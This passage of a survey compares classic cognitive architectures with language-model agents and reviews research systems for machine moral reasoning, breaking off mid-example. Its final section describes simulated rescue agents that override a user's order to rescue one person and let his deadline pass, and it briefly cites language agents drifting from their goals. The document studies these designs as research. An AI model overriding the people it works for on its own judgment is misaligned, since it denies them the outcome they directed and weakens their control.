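But even if an agent could have learned a rule, someone still wrote it. Taatgen proposed a stricter standard, under which modellers should show how a person would have learned each piece of knowledge in a model, or give evidence that it is innate. His past-tense model partly meets this standard because it learns the "-ed" rule by itself. Meeting it for TacAir-Soar would require showing how a trainee could learn more than 8,000 rules. The objection is therefore strongest against the largest applications, which are also the best evidence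 that the architectures can do demanding work.

### Does it matter that perception is missing?

Langley grants that the modules Soar and ACT-R used to control robots were arguably not part of the architectures' core theories. ICARUS does not model vision, and even ACT-R's visual system is mostly a theory of attention. It predicts which object the agent will look at, but does not explain how light on the retina becomes a recognised object.

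Langley does not think this is a serious gap. He argues that rats, pigeons and cockroaches perceive and move with great skill but are not intelligent, so these abilities cannot be central to intelligence. This shows at most that perception is not enough for intelligence. An agent might still need it, or think differently because of it.

ACT-R's history suggests that perception affects the rest of the design. Its developers first added perception and movement to get information in and commands out, but then found that they should redesign the goal and retrieval buffers to work more like the sensory ones. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a geometry proof is hard to do without a diagram to look at and mark. Some of the thinking in such a proof depends on the diagram.

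A commentator on the Newell Test made a similar point about driving. ACT-R's driving models matched people in a simulator, but neither the people nor the models could feel the road or hear from the engine when to change gear, so the match may not carry over to a real car. Subasioglu and Subasioglu go further and list combining senses in a body among their requirements for true intelligence.

Langley's position is reasonable for a theory of puzzle solving, where someone can describe the whole situation in a few symbols, but much less convincing for a household robot, which has to identify objects before any of its rules can match.

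### Could an architecture fit anything?

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that fitting a model to data is so easy that researchers learn very little from a good fit. In his response to the Newell Test, the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli took the argument further by comparing architectures to programming languages. Each can in principle imitate the others, so a successful model is no more evidence for its architecture than a good program is for the language it is written in.

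He used the past-tense model as his example. In ACT-R's explanation, only common verbs stay irregular because rare ones do not gain enough activation. But any learner with noisy examples needs more of them to learn an exception than to learn a rule. If so, the finding supports a general fact about learning and gives no special support to ACT-R.

Anderson and Lebiere reply that ACT-R rules many things out. A model cannot respond to a visual stimulus with a button press in less than 100 milliseconds, because detecting the stimulus and applying one rule take at least that long. It cannot remember a long list of digits read out at one per second unless it has learned special memory techniques. They also report that undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted actual response times without fitting any parameters to the data.

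That answers much of Roberts and Pashler's complaint, since a prediction with no adjusted settings can easily be wrong. It does less to answer Tadepalli, because a modeller can still change the rules until the predicted times are right. The visual-search example has this weakness, and so did the two rival models of the sugar factory.

Taatgen, who supports ACT-R, thought the Newell Test gave theories too much credit for what they cover and too little for what they exclude. He wanted a theory of language, for example, to identify languages that people could not have. He said ACT-R does not allow a language in which common verbs are regular and rare ones irregular. Finding such a language would count against ACT-R and, if Tadepalli is right, against most other theories of learning too.

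## How do they compare with agents built on large language models?

Agents built on large language models can now take on some unfamiliar tasks without a programmer preparing them for each one. Classic architectures have made the least progress in this area. A *large language model* is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. A *language agent* is a program that combines such a model, which it uses to choose actions, with memory, tools and a control loop. The classic architectures still specify some things more exactly, such as when an agent should drop a goal and what it does when it lacks the knowledge to continue. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

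### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays turn-based puzzle games without instructions. It has to explore each game, work out what its moves do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With a second harness, which preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

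ARC Prize's *Results* page has newer scores, up to 20 November 2026. This selection also shows ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of still puzzles:

| Model | Date of entry | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 94.2% | 99.09% |
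| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The GPT-6 entry matches the model's result with the second harness, so some other high scores probably come from similar set-ups. Differences between rows may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

The list contains no classic architecture, and nobody appears to have published an ARC-AGI-3 score for Soar, ACT-R or ICARUS. The test would probably be very hard for them. A Soar agent can look ahead only if it has rules for what each move does, but ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover what the moves do. An ICARUS agent could not form a belief about a game until someone had supplied concepts for the things on the screen. A programmer could write those concepts for a game she had studied, but the official scores come from games that are not fully public.

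ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers point out that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same result, which a household robot can't count on. Still, the test comes closer than most to measuring general intelligence in the sense of learning new tasks, and these models get less help than a human volunteer in a psychology experiment usually does.

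### What the harness adds

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that had worked out what a button did might have to work it out again on the next turn. OpenAI changed two settings, and the score tripled. One setting kept the reasoning from step to step, and the other summarised old material when the conversation grew too long, instead of cutting it off as the official harness did. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to compare models fairly.

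The harness also made a large difference for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with the setting at maximum. On the games it solved in both, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in the second harness.

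What an agent keeps from one step to the next is an architectural decision, and researchers on Soar and ACT-R have argued about it for decades. These results support their view that the fixed structure around an agent's knowledge has a large effect on what it can do. The results don't support any particular classic design, since keeping a record and summarising it is much simpler than ACT-R's activation or Soar's substates. The standard harness already let Astra carry forward notes it chose, so the gain came from preserving reasoning it had not written down.

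ARC Prize also noticed that Astra built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. Defenders of explicit architectures can cite this as evidence that symbols and rules help with planning. But no engineer built in the notation, so advocates of learned systems can reply that a good enough model will produce such structures when it needs them.

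### CoALA: language agents as cognitive architectures

Work connecting the two fields usually starts from CoALA, a framework for describing all language agents in terms taken from cognitive architectures. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* after noticing that people building these agents were using different words for similar parts.

They base the proposal on an analogy between language models and production rules. Before psychologists adopted them, production rules were a way to rewrite strings of symbols. A rule might say that XYZ can become XWZ. A language model also changes a string, by extending it. If *X* is the text so far and *Y* is a possible continuation, each step has this form:

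```
X  ->  X Y,   with probability P(Y | X)
```

*P(Y | X)* is the probability that the model gives to *Y* given *X*. The language model behaves as if it had an enormous number of rules and picked among them at random, favouring the likelier ones, but unlike a traditional production system, it contains no list of rules that someone can read.

An agent needs both rules and a way to determine which rule applies when. Sumers and colleagues suggest that programmers have been supplying this control for language models without calling it that. In self-critique, for instance, a program asks the model a question, then asks it to criticize its answer, and then asks for a better answer based on the criticism. Each step is a production that adds to the string, and the program fixes the order of the steps.

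CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision cycle. The memories follow Soar's division into a working memory and long-term stores for procedures, facts and episodes. *Internal* actions read or change those memories, while *external* ones affect the world. Suppose an agent has to book a train for someone:

1. The booking site reports that the 9:10 is full, and this enters working memory as text.
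2. The agent retrieves a fact, that the traveller must arrive by noon, and an episode, that she complained about a tight connection last month. Both retrievals are internal actions.
3. The language model proposes the 8:40 and the 9:40, and compares them.
4. The agent selects the 8:40 and sends the booking, which is an external action.
5. It stores what happened as a new episode, and the cycle begins again with the site's reply.

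A Soar programmer would recognise proposal, evaluation, selection and application in this. The third step is different. In Soar, someone has to write the rules that propose and compare trains, or the agent has to learn them from earlier problem solving. The language model can draw on a great deal of ordinary knowledge about trains and travellers, even though nobody prepared it for the task.

Sumers and colleagues think that cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because they worked only in situations that someone could describe in logical terms, and because they needed many hand-written rules. Language models ease both problems. But a programmer can't read a model's billions of parameters the way she could read those rules, and the agent's behavior is somewhat random.

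CoALA is a way to describe agents and find gaps in their designs, but it does not show that an agent organised like Soar will outperform one that isn't. Its terms can also hide differences between agents. Two agents may both be described as having an "episodic memory" when one has a searchable store of past events and the other has a log that it never reads.

### Which old mechanisms have language agents taken over?

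In July 2026, Fan and Lan tried to look beyond such labels by comparing ten historical architectures with eight families of general software for running language agents and forty-two more specialised systems. For each mechanism, they asked what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes, and whether the result affects later behaviour.

They scored every match on two separate scales. The first concerns lineage:

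- **E1:** the modern work names the old architecture as its source for the mechanism.
- **E2:** the modern system has a corresponding structure.
- **E3:** it solves the same problem with a different internal organisation.
- **E4:** the two look alike, but there is no evidence that one influenced the other.

The second scale, from D0 to D4, measures depth. A D0 system shares only an idea or label with the architecture. A D1 system has a function with a similar role, and a D2 system has explicit components and records for it. At D3, a definite event automatically triggers the mechanism. At D4, experience also changes how the mechanism works in future. The two scales are separate because a system may cite Soar but copy hardly any of it, or closely reproduce part of Soar even though its builders took nothing from it.

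Most of the old architectures have a modern counterpart at D3 or D4 for at least one mechanism. The exception is Hearsay-II, which reaches only D2. In this early system, separate specialists wrote partial solutions on a shared "blackboard".

The clearest case is ICARUS. Fan and Lan had listed the management of skills as a gap until they examined GraSP, a language agent that works roughly as follows:

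1. It retrieves stored skills that might suit the task and estimates its confidence in them from their past success.
2. If confidence is low, it falls back on ReAct, a simpler method that alternates between reasoning and acting.
3. Otherwise it arranges the skills in a graph, in which each has conditions for starting and expected effects.
4. It checks every step as it goes.
5. If a step fails, it tries a limited number of repairs, and if these fail too, it makes a new plan or switches to ReAct.

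These skills resemble those in ICARUS, but GraSP also checks how much to trust a skill before using it. Fan and Lan score GraSP E3 and D4, so they do not claim that it descends from ICARUS. They also leave open whether GraSP works outside the domains where its builders tested it.

Five gaps remained. In each, modern systems have some of the pieces, but none that Fan and Lan reviewed combines them:

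| Combination they did not find | Older source | What language agents already have |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in which activation, retrieval time and the value of the next action work together | ACT-R | Learned policies for what to store and keep |
| A failure of a known type that opens a protected subproblem, whose solution becomes a new rule | Soar | Error diagnosis, undoing and replaying steps, and learning from failures |
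| Competition for a small workspace, with a broadcast and learning about what to let in | LIDA | A workspace with broadcasts, and separately, learning which agents to include in a team |
| A lasting intention, with rules for reconsidering it and the power to change method midway | BDI and MIDCA | Explicit goals and plans, and changes of method between trials |
| One measure of uncertainty that governs effort, interruption and stopping throughout | EPIC and Sigma | Single decisions to ask for help, check or stop |

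The fourth gap repeats the old problem of bold and cautious agents. Fan and Lan cite one study in which language agents drift from their goals and another in which they settle too early on a consistent but wrong course. A record labeled "current goal" does not prevent either problem. To prevent them, the software has to specify which events allow the agent to drop the goal, and keep the model from changing it at any other time.

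They see another obstacle in how language agents store plans. The architecture fixes the meaning of an operator in Soar or a skill in ICARUS, but a language agent often saves its plans as ordinary sentences, whose effect depends on how the model reads them next time. After saving the note "avoid the slow supplier", the agent might later exclude that supplier altogether or merely rank it last.

The scores are provisional. The review is a preprint, and a single coder assigned the scores, so nobody knows whether a second person would assign the same ones. Each score records the deepest example found by 26 July 2026, not how common such systems are. The review makes no claim about performance. A combination may be missing because nobody has tried it or because it would not help.

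### Two ways to combine them

Some researchers have joined language models directly to explicit structures, and they disagree about which should control the other. In *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025), an architecture for robots that work with people, the explicit structure has control. HARMONIC has two layers. The upper layer is OntoAgent, an existing cognitive architecture with a large store of defined concepts, a memory of past events and an agenda of goals. The lower layer controls movement with *behaviour trees*, ordered sets of checks and actions in which avoiding collisions comes first.

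One demonstration has a robot helping a ship's mechanic called Daniel:

1. Daniel mentions that the engine is overheating. OntoAgent turns the sentence into a formal description of its meaning and infers that he wants the problem solved.
2. It adopts the goal of diagnosing the fault, searches its knowledge for causes, and suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat, giving the two equal weight.
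3. After more discussion, Daniel asks for a new thermostat. The plan for fetching one needs details that the robot lacks, so it asks him for them.
4. The lower layer searches the stores, picks up the part, brings it back and puts it down, while OntoAgent follows its progress.

When OntoAgent produces several sentences with the right meaning in this conversation, it uses a language model to select the one that best fits the context. Everything else the robot says or decides comes from structures that an engineer can inspect.

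Oruganti and colleagues ran this task in a simulated ship and with a robot arm on a table. They also had a simulated wheeled robot and a drone search an apartment for lost keys. The robots completed both tasks and explained what they were doing, but the evaluation was qualitative, with no success rates. The researchers did not compare HARMONIC with another system because they thought few existing systems were similar enough. They also put QR codes on the objects to simplify recognition. These demonstrations show that HARMONIC's two layers can work together, but they don't test the claim that it avoids the errors of language-model robots. The researchers plan to compare hallucination rates, efficiency and reliability.

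Oruganti and colleagues say the main limitation of their system is that someone has to keep adding knowledge at both levels. TacAir-Soar's builders had to do the same. Oruganti's group already uses language models to help people write this knowledge, and is working on robots that learn from instruction and demonstration.

Tycho reverses the arrangement by putting a language model in charge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes it as an agent in which the language model holds one growing conversation for each game. When it needs to plan, it can have another component write a program that simulates the game and test that program by trying to prove it wrong. The agent can then try out moves in the program before making them in the game, much as a Soar agent tries pouring water in a substate. In Soar, though, a programmer writes the rules for what pouring does.

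The listing, dated July 2026, reports that Tycho scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public demonstration games at a cost of $2,986. This is a community submission on games that anyone can study beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than a score on the official set. It also can't be compared with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent from the same month, because the games were different. Tycho doesn't obviously descend from a classic architecture, but it is relevant because a language model writes its explicit knowledge. If a language model can write and test usable rules for a situation it has just met, the old objection that explicit systems need too much hand-written knowledge is much weaker.

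Other researchers have combined the two approaches. Fan and Lan cite work on joining language models to ACT-R, and a BDI hybrid in which a language model operates inside a controller that keeps beliefs, goals and plans explicit. They regard the BDI hybrid as one of the few systems documented as descending from an older architecture, but with mechanisms that work only in its own domain.

### Predicting people with a language model

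ACT-R's strongest results are in modelling human behaviour, where language models now compete with it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records include more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts that person's next choice.

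Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. It predicted their choices better than established cognitive models in nearly every experiment where they made the comparison. It also did well when they changed an experiment's cover story or structure. The established models each described a particular kind of decision, such as how people weigh gambles or learn from rewards. None was a whole architecture, so the result does not show that Centaur predicts behavior better than ACT-R overall. But Centaur covered experiments that psychologists had needed many separate models to describe, which is the kind of breadth Newell asked for in 1973 when he wanted a single program to do all the small tasks.

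He also wanted the program to show how people do them, and critics object that Centaur doesn't. In their reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people manage about seven. A system can predict many choices correctly and still lack the limits that produce human behaviour. ACT-R has such limits, including one on remembering long lists of digits.

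The objection is strong against Centaur as an explanation, but weaker against it as a tool for improving other models. Binz and colleagues improved a simpler, readable model by studying the choices that it got wrong and Centaur predicted well. A choice that Centaur can predict follows some pattern, so a theorist whose model misses it knows there is something left to explain. ACT-R's modellers seldom have such a standard, so when their model fits the data fairly well, they can't easily tell whether the remaining error is noise or a fault in the theory.

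Cognitive architectures also predict more than choices. ACT-R predicts response times and explains why two tasks interfere with each other. To understand why a driver brakes late while talking on the phone, a psychologist needs that kind of explanation, not just a prediction of the delay.

### Does it matter how the system works?

Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish *human-level* intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from *human-like* intelligence, which means thinking the way they do. A system can have either without the other. Much of the argument between the two camps comes from confusing these two kinds of intelligence.

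Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, which they assess using a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose, but argue that performance should decide whether the models are intelligent. We judge one another the same way. A teacher decides whether a pupil understands fractions from what the pupil can do with them, without examining her brain.

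Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw the opposite conclusion from the same concession. They argue that researchers who cannot say where the abilities come from have no principled way to decide what to build next. They also object that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it, and that adding up scores from different tests does not necessarily measure any single capacity.

One of their examples is now out of date. They pointed out that systems that had mastered the first ARC test scored in the low single digits on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, but by November 2026 the best score was 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize. This doesn't refute their point about what tests measure, but it is a reason to be careful about treating any current failure as a sign that learned systems lack some essential mechanism. The first objection is also weaker than it looks, because developers made very large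 gains between July and September 2026 without an agreed theory of why their models work. Whatever its effect on understanding, the lack of a theory has not stopped progress.

An explicit structure has other advantages that do not depend on this argument. An engineer can look up why a HARMONIC robot suggested the thermostat and correct a false belief without retraining anything. This matters more when mistakes are serious. It helps less if the knowledge is incomplete, because even readable rules may not cover the case that arises.

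The mechanisms are easier to test than the general positions. Fan and Lan propose adding one missing combination at a time to a language agent, while keeping the model, prompt, tools, environment and budget the same. To test lasting intentions, an experimenter would run the agent with and without them and check whether having them makes it drift from its goal less often, without making it cling to plans that no longer make sense. If a simpler system did equally well, Fan and Lan would count that against the older idea.

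## What moral decisions have cognitive architectures been made to produce?

Researchers have used cognitive architectures to rate trolley problems, refuse improper orders and choose whom to rescue, mostly in small simulations. The researchers have nearly always supplied both the moral standard and the short list of options.

Researchers have built these systems with two aims. Some are models of how people make moral judgments, which succeed if they give the answers people give, including the mistaken ones. Others are *artificial moral agents*, machines designed to take moral considerations into account in their own decisions, which are supposed to act well by some standard. If most people would leave a food convoy on its route, even though redirecting it would save ten lives for every one lost, an accurate model of people would leave it there too. An agent meant to save as many lives as possible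 would fail by making the same choice.

Such an agent is *utilitarian*, meaning that it picks the action whose results do the most good overall. A *deontological* agent follows duties and prohibitions whatever the results. Langley cites psychological studies suggesting that people combine the two.

Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine of these systems in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. He summarised the results the original researchers reported without verifying them independently.

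### Morality as everyday thinking

In 2011, Wayne Iba and Pat Langley used ICARUS to argue that moral reasoning is a special case of everyday cognition. On this view, an agent doesn't need a separate moral faculty, because it can recognise a broken promise and weigh it against its other goals using the same processes it uses for a blocked road.

Langley describes their agent as attaching numeric values to the structures its rules generate. In ICARUS, such a structure could be the belief, inferred from a concept's definition, that the car has run a red light. The number would represent how bad that is. This design combines rules, which are usually associated with deontological theories, and numbers, which are usually associated with utilitarian ones.

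One of Langley's own examples shows how it might work. A man is driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement, but he takes care not to hit anyone. Suppose that an agent in his place gives a value of 1,000 to arriving in time, -10 to each red light it runs, -30 to driving on the pavement and -2,000 to hitting a pedestrian. These numbers are invented:

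| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every law and arrive too late | 0 | 0 |
| Run five red lights and use the pavement once | 1,000 - 50 - 30 | 920 |
| Take a short cut that hits a pedestrian | 1,000 - 2,000 | -1,000 |

The agent breaks the traffic laws but does not harm the pedestrian. If the friend were only late for a film, and arriving on time were worth 5, the agent would not run even one red light. It uses the same procedure in both cases, and no part of that procedure is specific to moral decisions.

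Langley later proposed treating norms as a kind of goal, to bring about certain states or actions and avoid others. If this works, an agent that can explain its ordinary decisions could also justify its moral ones without extra mechanisms. He regards this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by building the two abilities separately, merging them, and seeing whether the combined agent gives acceptable justifications. He acknowledges that norms may differ from ordinary goals. For example, an emergency makes running a red light more acceptable without making it a less serious violation, which a single number for each norm does not capture.

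Iba and Langley presented ICARUS as a theory of human thought, so their agent belongs with the models of how people make moral judgments. By implementing their view, they showed that a general-purpose architecture can represent moral considerations. This does not establish that people think this way, because a programmer could also make a general-purpose system imitate a specialised one.

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* (Cohen, Quinlan and Liu, 2023) presents a model in which people judge moral dilemmas with the same process they use for other choices. The model predicts both their answers and how long they take from how much they value what is at stake. *Atlas of Moral Psychology* (2018) cites studies in which moral and non-moral thinking drew on shared resources when people evaluated options, reasoned, imagined things and worked out what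 others were thinking.

Kürthy (2019) defends the opposing approach, which models moral psychology on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky holds that people have a faculty dedicated to language, and by analogy they would also have one for moral judgement. If so, an ICARUS agent could give the same answers as people but reach them through a different process.

### A moral decision in LIDA

Wallach and colleagues are more cautious than Iba and Langley. They think that many moral decisions use the same mechanisms as other decisions, but that some may need additional ones. They distinguish *top-down* approaches, which start from a theory or rules such as the Ten Commandments, from *bottom-up* approaches, which rely on learning, development or evolution. They argue that LIDA, a general model of human thinking, can make moral decisions by combining bottom-up feelings and learned tendencies with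 explicit top-down rules.

Suppose that a LIDA agent works in a warehouse. It has promised a colleague to keep quiet about his mistake, and the manager now asks what happened. The case is invented, but the steps follow the mechanisms that Wallach and colleagues describe:

1. The agent recognises the question. This calls up a memory of the promise and a feeling of unease.
2. A proposal to tell the manager wins the competition for attention, which starts a timer.
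3. The rule that one should keep promises comes to attention as an objection and stops the timer.
4. Another idea wins attention. The colleague stacked some crates badly, and they could fall on someone. This supports telling the manager and restarts the timer.
5. No further objection arises before the timer runs out, so the agent tells her.

If the outcome is good, the agent becomes more likely to respond the same way again. Wallach and colleagues count quick, habitual responses as moral behaviour too, and suggest that LIDA could produce them in a single cycle. They want such an agent to consider as much morally relevant information as it can in the time available, but don't expect it to be a perfect utilitarian or a perfect follower of duties.

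This was a plan for a moral agent, written before much of LIDA existed as a program.

Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin later built a much simpler LIDA agent that cares for patients in a simulation. While feeding one patient, it may hear an urgent or non-urgent call from elsewhere and has to decide whether to finish the feeding first. It follows a few fixed constraints. According to Hajdas, Madl and Franklin found complete ethical theories too hard to implement, especially when an action affects several people. They reported no evaluation beyond the simulation.

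### MoralDM: when people ignore the numbers

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a model of how people answer moral dilemmas. MoralDM combines several reasoning programs with a store of 1.2 million facts. It is narrower than a cognitive architecture because it answers written dilemmas and does not act in an environment.

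The model in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) concerns *sacred values*, such as human life, which people refuse to trade for anything else. When a choice involves a sacred value, people pay less attention to the size of the consequences and often prefer doing nothing to violating the value. Dehghani contrasts findings like these with the economists' view that people carefully weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every choice.

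The convoy dilemma comes from the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. Food trucks are heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting them to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. The participants tended to leave the convoy alone. MoralDM reaches the same answer as follows:

1. A language program, with some human help, translates a simplified version of the story into logical statements.
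2. MoralDM adds up the consequences. Redirecting the convoy scores 1,000 - 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores -900.
3. Fixed rules check for sacred values and find one, because redirecting the convoy would cause deaths.
4. MoralDM decides whether the two totals are close or far apart. The sacred value makes it less sensitive to numbers, so it treats them as close.
5. It therefore picks the option that does not violate the sacred value, which is to do nothing.

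MoralDM picks the option with the higher total when no sacred value is involved, or when one is involved but the totals still count as far apart.

The fourth step uses this test:

```
A and B are close if  |A - B| <= k * (the larger of |A| and |B|)
```

*A* and *B* are the totals, the vertical bars mean the sign does not matter, and *k* sets how insensitive MoralDM is to numbers. *k* starts as 1 - |*A*|/|*B*|. If the totals are 50 and 200, *k* is 0.75. The difference of 150 is exactly 0.75 times 200, so the case is on the boundary between close and far apart. A sacred value raises *k* by about 0.33, so the totals count as close. Without one, *k* falls by the same amount, and they count as far apart.

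Under these formulas, when both totals are positive, a sacred value makes even one life and a million lives count as close, unless MoralDM changes *k* because of another feature of the case, such as whether the action causes harm directly or indirectly. But the formulas do not reproduce the convoy example. Its totals of 900 and -900 differ by 1,800, which is too much to count as close when *k* is at most 1, so the published description seems to contain an error or leave something out.

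A second part of MoralDM works by analogy. It compares the new dilemma with every one it has already solved, looking for the same pattern of causes and choices even when the stories differ. The convoy resembles a case in which moving road-safety funds would save 200 lives in one area but lead to 50 deaths in another. MoralDM had decided not to move the funds, so it leaves the convoy alone. It accepts an analogy only if the cases are similar enough and the two totals are close in both cases or far apart in both. If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules.

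Dehghani and colleagues first tested MoralDM on eight dilemmas from psychology experiments, and it matched the participants' choice on all eight. Analogy failed on three of these, but the rules supplied the answer. In all eight, though, people had chosen the option with the lower total, so a program that always picked the lower total would have matched them too. The test shows that MoralDM can choose the option with the lower total, but not that it can distinguish cases where people would choose that option from cases where they wouldn't.

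MoralDM was then tested on all 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's study, eight of which had to be translated by hand. It answered 8 correctly using only rules, 11 using only analogy, and 11 using both. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, it had no rule identifying Israeli land as a sacred value for Israelis, but it found the answer by analogy with other dilemmas.

In the last experiment, the analogy program received different numbers of solved cases. With more cases, it answered more dilemmas correctly, mainly because it left fewer unanswered. Its share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The solved cases were ones in which the program had agreed with people, so it was learning from examples that someone had checked.

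### Two explanations of the trolley problem

MoralDM was tested only against people's choices. In *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, which Hajdas summarises, S. Bretz and Ron Sun's CLARION models also had to match how acceptable people find an action and how quickly they decide. The study used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person. In one version, the agent pushes a person onto the tracks by hand, and in another it presses a button that drops a person onto them.

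The first model treats moral judgement as a conflict between emotion and reason. Emotion quickly produces a deontological answer, such as "pushing someone is wrong", while slower reasoning produces a utilitarian one. In the second model, explicit and implicit processes interact and the agent's motives influence both, so emotion and reason are not strictly divided.

The first model reproduced part of the pattern in the human ratings but failed on *impersonal* dilemmas, in which the agent causes harm at a distance. The second captured all the main features of the data. Bretz and Sun concluded that motives may explain moral judgement better than a conflict between emotion and reason.

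Both models ran in CLARION, so comparing them tests two theories of moral judgement but gives little evidence about whether CLARION is better than another architecture. Hajdas does not report how closely either model fitted or how many settings Bretz and Sun could adjust, which matters because CLARION is so flexible. The second model's success would be more convincing if the model also predicted judgements on dilemmas that Bretz and Sun had not used to build it.

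### Robots that refuse and an agent that resists

A robot may have to act on its moral judgement when someone tells it to do otherwise. Ryan Blake Jackson and colleagues used DIARC, the robot-control architecture that other researchers connected to ICARUS and ACT-R, for a robot that enforced social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot entered rooms and photographed the people in them. The researchers gave it norms that depended on the place, including one against taking photographs in a bathroom.

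According to Hajdas's summary, the researchers tested whether the robot would refuse to take a picture in the bathroom. They also examined its logs to see whether it could propose a plan or justify its disobedience. The robot passed, which showed that it could connect a norm to its location and act on that norm. But the researchers had written the norm for that kind of room, so the test did not show what the robot would do in a doctor's surgery, where privacy matters for similar reasons.

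A robot may refuse an order for reasons that aren't moral. Langley describes an interactive robot by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that uses five types of explanation for why it can't carry out a task, including that it lacks the knowledge or the physical ability. Knowing the reason helps the person giving the order, who might be able to teach the robot a missing skill but should respond differently to a moral objection.

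A norm may also affect which goals an agent adopts. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) describes work on agents that apply norms and other constraints when they form a goal and when they plan how to reach it. Prior training alone is not enough for this, because constraints come from many sources and the world keeps changing.

Engineers can try to establish in advance that an agent will keep to its norms by using *formal verification*, which means proving that a program has a certain property in every possible run. A test shows only what happened in one run. *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a review of models for ethical agents, covers verification separately from decision-making methods. A belief-desire-intention agent suits verification well because its beliefs, plans and intentions are explicit. If the pandemic robot were such an agent, an engineer might prove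 that it never intends to take a photograph while it believes it is in a bathroom. The robot could still mistake a bathroom for an office and photograph someone there, because the proof covers what the robot believes and intends, not whether its beliefs are correct.

An agent can also know the right action and still fail to perform it. Paul Bello and Will Bridewell modelled self-control in ARCADIA, an architecture designed partly to explain intentional action. They regard self-control as a foundation for moral behaviour under any ethical theory. In their simulation, returning a green key to base counts as good. While carrying the green key, the agent comes across a yellow key that it should not pick up. It passes if it resists the yellow key and delivers the green one.

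An agent with no interest in yellow keys would pass too, so the model is informative only to the extent that ARCADIA represents a real pull toward the wrong key. Hajdas reports that Bello and Bridewell want a more robust representation of desires and acknowledge that they wrote the detection of conflicts between actions directly into the program. They describe the model as an incomplete prototype.

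### An order to rescue one person

A rescue robot may have to choose between the person it was sent to save and someone else it meets on the way. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five ways of handling this choice in a simulated search-and-rescue grid.

The agent drives a vehicle with room for two people, and a user tells it to rescue one particular person. Everyone in the grid has a deadline by which the agent must reach them. Some squares are hazardous, and crossing one takes extra time and violates a norm. In the researchers' example, the user assigns John, but Sheila and Max also need help:

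| Agent | What guides it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | The order | Drives straight toward John through the hazards |
| Utilitarian | The order and the chance to help others | Crosses hazards to reach Sheila, and misses John's deadline |
| Deontic | The order and the norm | Takes a safe route and rescues John |
| Utilitarian-deontic | The order, the norm and the chance to help others | Takes a safe route to Sheila, and misses John's deadline |
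| Dutiful | All of these, plus its commitment to John | Takes a safe route to John, then rescues Max |

All five agents have the same planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones. They differ in the rules that let them change their plan along the way, so the comparison is better controlled than one between separately built systems. The utilitarian agent stops for someone if this would raise the following score:

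```
U = 100*rescued + 50*carrying - 100*dead - hazard exposure - time
```

*Rescued*, *carrying* and *dead* are numbers of people. Suppose the agent could reach Sheila in 8 units of time without crossing a hazard. Picking her up would add 50 points and the delay would subtract 8, so the score would rise by 42 and the agent would go to her.

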